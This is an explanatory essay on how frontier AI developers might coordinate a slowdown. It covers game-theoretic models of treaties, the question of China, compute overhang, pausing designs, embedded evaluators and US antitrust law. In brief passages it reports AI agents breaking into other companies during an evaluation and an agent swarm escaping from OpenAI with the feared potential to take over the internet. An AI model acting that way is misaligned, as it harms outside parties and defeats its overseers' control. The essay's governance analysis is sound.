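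Suppose there are ten developers. A developer that holds back loses 5 units, but makes all ten, including itself, safer by an amount worth 2 units each. No developer holds back alone, because it would lose 5 units to gain 2. If three hold back together, each comes out ahead by 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 unit. All three stay in the agreement because if one left, the other two would each be losing 5 units to gain 4, so they would stop holding back too, and the one that left would lose its net gain of 1 unit.

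If a fourth developer joins, each member gets 3. But any member could leave and get 6 without holding back, because the other three would still find it worth holding back. Members of larger groups have the same incentive to leave, so the agreement settles at three members, although each of the ten developers would get 15 if all of them held back.

If each developer gave up 19 units by holding back, rather than 5, all ten would join, because the agreement would be worthwhile only with everyone in it and would collapse if anyone left. But each would gain just one unit. Barrett found more generally that self-enforcing agreements can attract many countries when there is little to gain from cooperating, but only a few when there is a lot to gain. In later work he found that negotiators can sometimes keep more countries in by asking less of each.

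Only a handful of companies lead in AI, so even a coalition of three might cover much of the frontier. But the incentive to leave is stronger than in Barrett's models. Like a country that stays out of an emissions treaty and enjoys cleaner air at other countries' expense, a developer that stays out of a slowdown benefits from the members' restraint, but it also takes their customers and may take the lead.

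Fear of a catastrophe can keep more parties in an agreement, but only under conditions that AI developers don't meet. Barrett's *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013) considers a climate that collapses beyond a certain level of emissions. If countries know that level and the collapse would be bad enough, each has a reason to do its share, because one country's failure would cause the collapse. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually destroys cooperation, because no country can tell whether its own restraint will matter, while uncertainty about how bad the collapse would be makes little difference. AI developers don't know where their threshold lies, because nobody knows which model would be the first that its makers could not control. Research that located this threshold might therefore do more for an agreement than further evidence of how bad crossing it would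 be.

### Secret projects, open models and copied ones

A pact's members have to worry about little-known developers as well as famous companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects would have the chips to take the lead, but the least cautious of those that do may decide for everyone. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

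A signatory that secretly continues the work a pact restricts is also, in effect, an outsider. In September 2026, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. In the worked example, a company that signed the pact and kept such a project running would count as the fourth developer without the others knowing. A pact therefore needs some way to verify compliance, or it may favor the members most willing to cheat.

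Open-weight models pose a different problem, because no pact can recall a model that people have already copied. Their developers publish the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which would leave more countries able to build on Chinese models if American companies stopped. But people who build on a published model depend on its developer to publish a better one. If the strongest open developers joined a pact, many of these outsiders would slow down too.

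The same is true of outsiders that steal. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation comes from a rival government, but the companies' defenses were weak enough to make it plausible. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top levels would stop a determined state. Most experts put AI companies at level two or three. Competitors can also train their own model on a better model's answers without breaking in.

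Leaders lose less of their lead by pausing if outsiders depend on stealing from them, although people usually mention theft as a reason to race harder. Suppose half of an outsider's progress comes from copying the leaders. When the leaders stop, the outsider advances at half speed, so a six-month pause shortens their lead by only three months. In the second row of the table, the outsider's chance of winning under the pact would then be 16% instead of 25%, and the pact would cut the total risk from 13% to 10.6% instead of raising it slightly. This works only if the members also stop building stronger models internally, since outsiders could steal those too.

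### Whether China would pause

The US government's main argument against a pause is that China would not join it. In September 2026, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which benefit when the government fears falling behind. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful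 H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed that nothing mattered except winning the race.

This evidence counts against the claim that China is already racing, but Bessent's claim was about what China would do if the United States stopped. Chinese companies that are not racing now could still keep working at their present speed, and they would take the lead if American companies paused for long enough. To join the pause, China would have to give up that chance to lead. It doesn't have the chance yet, so its present conduct can't show whether it would give it up.

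The two governments' talks in 2026 did little to settle the question. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By late September officials had held a first dialogue on AI, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, said the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and hold its next round in November.

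Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

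An incident channel and a principle about military decisions don't limit what any developer may build, so even a government determined to race could accept both. With them in place, officials on each side know whom to call, which a later agreement would need.

### Outsiders share the danger

Grace objects to assuming that China, or any other outsider, won't slow down. She argues that if AI is likely to kill everyone, outsiders have the same reason to slow down as everyone else. She compares building such AI to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody would gain from it.

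She also notes that the objection implies China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to accept. In Shenzhen, Xi came closer to such a proposal than Trump did by calling for human control, but that is far less than an offer to pause.

Grace gives some evidence that very different countries can be cautious about the same technology. Countries with very different cultures have held back from human cloning and from genetically modifying people, mostly without any agreement, even though she thinks this work could make a country more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. But the advantages of cloning would take a generation to appear, so a government that holds back doesn't have to fear that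 a rival will overpower it within a few years, as it might with AI.

Her argument is also weaker for moderate risks. An outsider that puts the chance of disaster at 5% may accept that risk for a large enough prize, and a well-informed outsider may believe the chance is that low. In 2022 Grace reported that the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. Even a risk that high would leave two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma in her first example.

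### Whether to race an outsider that won't stop

If a developer stays out of the pact, the members have to decide whether to keep to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this choice for two countries. They start with payoffs that reflect the view of people who favor racing, then revise them in two steps.

| A country's result if | Advocates of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that victory is decisive |
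|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| it races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| it holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mutual race has a lower payoff because racing raises several risks at once, and technical research addresses only some of them. Even if researchers learned to make AI systems do exactly what their makers intended, a few people could still use such a system to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop a country from completing one. AI might also help one side find the other's nuclear submarines, which would make both quicker to fire in a crisis. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, negotiations and trust between governments.

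Agreements that leave some developers out reduce what a developer gains by racing alone, because a slightly better AI may not bring lasting dominance. A developer might need to be many generations ahead to dominate, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centers.

Under the original payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Under the revised payoffs, it gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. So if its decision had no effect on its rival, racing would still be the safer choice, because it would never leave the country worse off.

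The case against racing depends on one country's choice affecting the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because a country that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does, so that racing gives the country a payoff of 1. Holding back gives it 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. If the rival races anyway with probability y, the expected payoff from holding back is 3(1 − y), which is better than racing as long as y is below two thirds. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their payoffs mainly to rank the outcomes. But the example shows that holding back can be worthwhile even if a country is not confident that its rival will do the same.

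They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, an assumption they call unrealistic. The assumption would also matter less if human extinction were much worse than a rival's victory, as they think it may be. If a mutual race were worth less than 0 in the table, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

### What piles up during a pause

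Even an agreement that every developer joined would have to deal with overhang, the chips, data and methods that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose that every year the supply of chips doubles and better methods double what each chip can do, so developers can put four times as much effective computing power into their models. If they stop training new models for two years while chip production and research continue, they can use 16 times as much as soon as the pause ends. Without the pause, they would have reached the same point in two fourfold steps, with a year to study the results of the first before taking the second.

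In that case the pause achieves less than it seems to. The developers end up where they would have been anyway, and nobody has seen the models in between. Grace lists this among several arguments that faster progress now could be safer. Steady progress makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead of the others. It also gives people a more accurate idea of what AI can do, so they are less likely to rely on a system that turns out to be far more powerful than they expected. She finds these arguments plausible but knows of no analysis that settles them.

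One answer is to limit chips as well as training. If the chip supply stopped growing during the two years, only the methods would improve, and the jump would be fourfold instead of sixteenfold. Governments can restrict chip production and sales more easily than ideas. But limiting chips would not work forever. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better methods will eventually let developers do without large data centers, and Rendall and colleagues expect them to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, concludes that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

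Postponing it may still be very valuable. Grace points out that a year's delay gives eight billion people more time to make things better, and that politics and public opinion can change quickly, as opinion about the coronavirus did in February 2020. A government that refuses to negotiate this year may have a different leader in two years.

The timing of a pause also affects its value. Safety researchers may get more done when they can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so if developers can pause for only one year, they might do best to wait until such systems exist. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case for racing. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States get that far ahead without a fight, or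 that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

Waiting to pause also has a drawback when some developers are outside the agreement. Near the end of a race, an outsider may need only a few months to finish, and a pause could give it those months. Delay causes a similar problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep racing if they put off restraint until capabilities are far beyond what safety research can handle.

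Slowing down avoids some of these problems better than stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to learn from each generation of models. Development at half speed would give them twice as long with each generation, and fewer unused resources would build up than during a stop.

In a partial agreement, a stock of unused chips can even be useful. Members that could quickly resume training would lose less if an outsider came close to overtaking them, so they could hold back for longer. But each member could also use its stock to overtake the others, and the gain from breaking the pause first would grow the longer the pause lasted.

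## How an agreement to slow down would work, and whether competitors may make one

Developers that agree to slow down have to settle in advance when the slowdown starts, what each of them must stop doing, how the others can check, what happens to a developer that cheats, and when work may resume. These terms need to be specific, or each company can interpret them in its own favor. But a detailed contract among competitors to hold back their products is the kind of agreement that American antitrust law exists largely to prevent.

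### When to stop, what to stop and when to resume

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early design, coordinated pausing, in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
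3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step protects developers that test honestly. If only the company that found a problem had to stop, it would fall behind rivals that had tested less carefully, and every company would have a reason not to look for problems.

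This protection is incomplete, because a company that triggers a pause can still lose its whole lead, though it won't fall behind a rival that keeps to the rules. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, A's newest model fails a test, and the investigation takes three months. B has no similar model yet, so it has nothing to pause and keeps working on weaker ones. When A resumes, its lead has shrunk to three months. If the investigation took nine months, B would catch up after six and then have to stop as well.

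Because a test result triggers the pause, developers don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is in general, only on which results are alarming. But a test detects only the dangers its designers thought of, and it can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an evaluation, so the harm came before any result could have triggered a pause.

Some proposals from 2026 rely less on a single alarm. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the government continually measure AI capabilities, perhaps with a score that combines many benchmarks, and use the results to adjust rules on how companies divide their computing power. Keeping some benchmarks private would make the score harder to game.

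Developers also have to decide what counts as stopping. Coordinated pausing covers only models like the one that failed, so its scope depends on who decides which models are alike. Under pacing, as Amodei describes it, companies would keep training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Another option is to limit which models companies use for AI research. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model can.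 In December Amodei called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic was already applying a version of this limit internally.

For the agreement to hold, each developer has to expect to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. In Grace's first game, racing gains a developer nine units, so a penalty of more than nine is enough if every breach is caught. If evaluators catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 18. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 90, which a company may be unable to pay. Rivals can also punish a breach by racing again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but that brings back the danger they were trying to avoid.

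The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) objects that even reliably detecting violations wouldn't be enough, because governments that kept to a pause couldn't force a sufficiently powerful country to do the same. This is a serious problem for a treaty between great powers, but a less serious one for an agreement among American companies, since American courts and regulators can punish any of them.

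The last question is how the slowdown ends. A fixed date is easy to check, but it lets everyone restart even if the problem is unsolved. A safety threshold avoids this, but the pause could last for years if nobody can meet the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI employee who wants to pace AI but vows to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

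Somebody also has to judge whether a developer has met the threshold. A company that judges this for itself has the same reason to hurry as one that decides for itself whether to stop. Anthropic acknowledges in its essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose answers to these questions.

### What developers have asked for and what they have promised

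In its June essay, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals did the same, but it set demanding conditions. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic noted that one company could pause immediately, but thought this would mostly change who was in the lead. Its only immediate commitment was to study how a verifiable slowdown could work and to bring people together to discuss it.

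The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, also concerns preparation. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

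Some people who signed this modest request would probably not have signed a call for an immediate pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of independent pressure from employees than their number suggests. Mowshowitz reproduces a count that used LinkedIn figures for workforce size and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

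Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement was too soft. "Emerging risks", for example, could mean either the break-ins that had already happened or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people with different fears support the same request. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, had made a bolder appeal, calling on every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

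In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, some politicians urged frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, without waiting for Washington, and to let third parties verify it. They said this would not replace government action, which they expected to be too slow.

Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models are more useful to study, and he believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that had escaped from OpenAI could take over the entire internet.

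Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second depends on its competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it are legally difficult and need government support.

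His rivals replied within a day, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported.

| Company leader | Public position | New commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the growth of capabilities | Employee-like access for evaluators |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Supports the call to slow down | The same access |
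| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is right but the details need work | None |

None of the four named a speed, a date or a model that their company would hold back. Each could agree in public that the industry should slow down and still train at full speed without breaking his word. Even the two promises of access were voluntary, so a company that withdrew access would damage its reputation but would not break a contract with its rivals.

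### What evaluators can see

Anthropic distinguishes between detecting a breach and verifying that there isn't one. Detection is easier, because inspectors who find one secret training run have proved that someone is cheating, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place. Even detection is harder for AI than for most weapons, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it runs on also have many ordinary uses. Countries have built inspection systems for other complex technologies, including nuclear missiles, but this took decades.

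Embedded evaluators avoid part of this problem by working inside the company. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both its finished models and how it trains them. This goes further than Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls only for developers to have at least one qualified outsider publish a review of their tests and risk reports. An evaluator who sees training in progress could notice a prohibited project months before its release.

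Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

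METR soon proved willing to contradict its host. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

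That may be enough for an agreement on pace, since rivals need only a trusted report that Anthropic is keeping to its limit. But it puts a heavy burden on METR's six staff. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees listed on LinkedIn in July, or more than 900 for each of them.

Evaluators also can't see into companies that haven't invited them, so they can't rule out a secret project elsewhere or a stolen model running on someone else's chips. And they can't yet settle the most important question about the models they do see, because, as a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement wrote, people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". So an evaluator could confirm that every company had followed an agreement, and the agreement could still turn out to be too weak.

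Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR has no such power; it can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company or alert its rivals, but someone else has to act. Amodei's plan partly addresses this objection, since he also wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators.

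Checking compliance worldwide would be much more intrusive. The Internet Governance Project argues that a working pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing everywhere, and that countries and companies would not want foreign inspectors to see their most advanced technology. Inspectors could intrude less by watching only the largest data centers, but this would work only while building a frontier model requires one.

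### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without considering why the competitors made them.

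Suppose three bakeries share a laboratory that tests flour for contamination. If someone sued, a court would ask how the arrangement affected competition and would probably allow it. If the same bakeries agreed to bake fewer loaves, they would be breaking the law, even if their goal was for people to eat less bread.

A joint pause looks like the second agreement, because AI companies would be promising one another to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college football, that courts automatically condemn agreements to limit output because they are so likely to harm competition. But it made an exception in that case because sports teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules. Felstead notes that courts may also hesitate to apply the automatic rule to unfamiliar types of arrangement, and developers could argue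 that a safety pause is one of these.

Even if a court agreed to weigh the effects of a pause, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous for its customers.

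Developers that paused together would be making much the same argument to the court, that competition pushes them to release dangerous systems and they therefore have to restrain it. Felstead sees a possible difference in that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies, so a court might be more lenient toward a pause that followed a failed safety test and had outside monitors. Nobody can be sure how a court would rule, and a company's lawyers have to advise it before a court has decided.

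The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assessed each one.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | High, because it resembles a limit on output |
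| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | In between |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The mutual auditor is meant to achieve the effect of an agreement without one. Each company promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model or a competitor's fails a test. The companies sign nothing with each other, but one company's failure still stops the others' work, and a court could treat the whole arrangement as a single restraint of trade. The companies would have a better defense if the auditor were independent and the tests left it no discretion.

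Felstead notes that firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, monitoring and penalties make a pause more likely to work but are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists. A loose understanding would carry less legal risk but would be much less useful when developers are racing each other.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival that was close to building AGI could run into the same problem. OpenAI is free to stop competing on its own. But assisting another company requires that company's cooperation, and Felstead thinks an agreement to assist might count as an illegal restriction of output.

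Shared safety testing carries much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most arrangements in which companies test one another's models, share incident reports or build models together for safety research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many such projects if the companies make a contract. Companies that notify the government of a project can also limit any antitrust damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount.

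When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models could reveal a danger before it reached anyone, but each company could also learn what its competitor was about to sell and when. Courts worry about such exchanges because rivals who know each other's plans can compete less without ever agreeing to. Companies could reduce the risk by giving the unreleased models to an outside evaluator. The research law excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of products, so it protects the testing but probably not a pause that follows from it.

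The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases under the Sherman Act. Private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. Even if federal officials promised not to sue a company, states and private plaintiffs still could. New York's legislators were urging developers to negotiate limits with one another, but the state's attorney general could in principle challenge any resulting agreement.

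### The subscribers' lawsuit

The chatbot subscribers who sued on September 18, 2026, over the developers' public support for Amodei's essay were private plaintiffs of this kind. They brought a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

The complaint says that a slowdown makes subscriptions worth less. It also says that private pacts make AI less safe, because a few companies would decide among themselves how much danger the public should accept. These claims are in tension, since a pact that slowed development would give safety researchers more time, and subscribers would lose little from one that didn't. But both claims could be true, for instance if companies held back useful products while continuing risky research in private.

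To win under Section 1, the subscribers have to prove an agreement. The public statements are weak evidence of one. Musk endorsed an argument, Hassabis endorsed a direction, and Altman promised to let in evaluators, which doesn't restrict what OpenAI can build. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that companies don't break the law merely by behaving alike, even when each is watching what the others do. The subscribers would have a stronger case if the companies had discussed limits privately or if they all slowed down soon after talking.

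The complaint's allegations are unproven, and a case like this can take years. Developers will probably have to decide how to coordinate before any court rules on whether the September statements were lawful. That uncertainty may deter them even if the subscribers eventually lose, because defending the case costs money and every private conversation about safety could become evidence. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, mentioned antitrust law as one difficulty in arranging a slowdown.

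### Whether developers should have a waiver

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for one, as Huamani reported. Both may be right, because they could be talking about different activities. Companies can already test models together and exchange many safety findings at little legal risk. Agreeing on how fast to develop new models would be legally risky, but it is the part of Amodei's plan that would do most to end a race.

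Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and explain how companies could organize safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pause could be very profitable for companies that already lead the market. They would save the cost of training new models while customers kept paying for the old ones, and they could present this as a sacrifice. Companies in older industries have also given public-spirited reasons for agreeing to hold back.

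Other critics worry less about secret deals than about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to suit itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, says that Amodei's warnings of doom "conveniently crush his competition". Strict testing rules could help large companies, which can afford tests that small rivals can't. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that it didn't lead him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, even though he asked everyone to slow down.

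Amodei has some answers to this. The rules he proposed in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, apply only to models above a computing-power threshold, so they would bind Anthropic but exempt most small companies. He also wanted safeguards against political favoritism, and would let the government block a model only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. His financial interest is a reason to check his proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public.

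The more practical question is how to allow a safety pause without also allowing a cartel. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and suggests several narrower changes:

- Congress could amend the law on joint research to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger. The process would have to be open, limited in time and subject to review.
- Congress could protect the exchange of information about serious AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
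- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones.
- Companies could describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask how it would respond.

The last two are quicker because they don't need Congress, but neither stops a private lawsuit. Guidelines can also change between administrations, or even within one. A company that needs several years of legal certainty can get it only from a statute.

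Congress could also order developers to stop when their models cross a defined threshold. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. A law would also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, and it could carry penalties, which METR's evaluators cannot impose. In June Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and asked for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. His December essay went further, with five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include evaluators with employee-like access, the speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing itself.

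The government has already shown that it can stop a release quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. But those interventions only restricted who could use finished models. The companies could still build and run what they wanted internally, which is where a race to automate AI research would mostly take place.

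In June Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. The outlook changed somewhat in November, when Democrats won control of both houses, starting in January 2027. To pass a law, Congress would still have to define the threshold, choose the judges and resist lobbying by the companies the law would restrain. Passing it would also take time, and the developers asking for it expect AI research to speed up while they wait.

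## What happened when competitors in other industries cooperated on safety

Until Congress passes a law, AI developers can only cooperate voluntarily. Companies in other industries have done this for decades, sometimes to make their products safer, but also to avoid having to improve them.

In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued that although everyone working together is much better than everyone acting alone, a step towards working together isn't always an improvement. Collusion, for example, benefits the few who coordinate at the expense of people outside the group. Voters lose when a lobbyist bribes a politician, and customers lose when sellers agree to raise prices.

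Many institutions work only because they make collusion difficult. Suppose a policy would cost each of 1,000 voters $100, and each voter has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote. Selling a vote then costs the seller about $1 on average, so a bribe of $5 may be enough. For about $2,500, someone could buy a majority and impose losses of $100,000. A secret ballot prevents this because voters can't prove to a buyer how they voted.

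Collusion is hard to recognize from the outside. In Buterin's example, sellers acting independently might charge between $5 and $10, while colluding sellers might charge between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 could come from either group. Similarly, an AI developer that delays a model by six months may be testing it thoroughly or helping a rival. A rule against late releases would penalize both kinds of delay, so regulators need to know how the developer decided to delay.

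Companies that cooperate easily on harmless things may still find it hard to collude. The operators of Ethereum can agree to raise its capacity, but if they planned an attack, some might refuse to join, demand concessions or alert the public. Users could also copy the software and continue without the attackers. Users of another blockchain, Steem, did this after a hostile takeover attempt, and deleted most of the coins used to vote for it. The public doesn't have this remedy against a group of AI companies, because outsiders can't copy their secret models or data centers.

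Better tools for coordination could help both careful developers and conspirators. Forethought expects AI systems to negotiate deals and check compliance without revealing either side's secrets, which would make a slowdown easier to verify. It warns that the same confidential tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plot a coup. It still favors building some of them, partly because they would also help the rest of society organize against such plots.

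### Carmakers and exhaust fumes

In 1955 the main American carmakers agreed to work together to reduce the exhaust fumes that cause smog. TIME's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government encouraged this kind of cooperation. The companies shared technical data but also agreed that none would announce a new pollution-control device without the others' consent, as Judge Real (1973) explained in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. A company that found a good solution first therefore couldn't use it to win customers without its rivals' permission.

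The Justice Department sued the companies in January 1969, alleging that they had cooperated to hold back pollution control. One example was a part, costing buyers $5 to $10, that feeds unburned gasoline back into the engine. The companies fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models, but the department said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. Fifteen states made the same allegation in State of Washington et al.'s *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), and added that at least some manufacturers had been willing to go ahead sooner.

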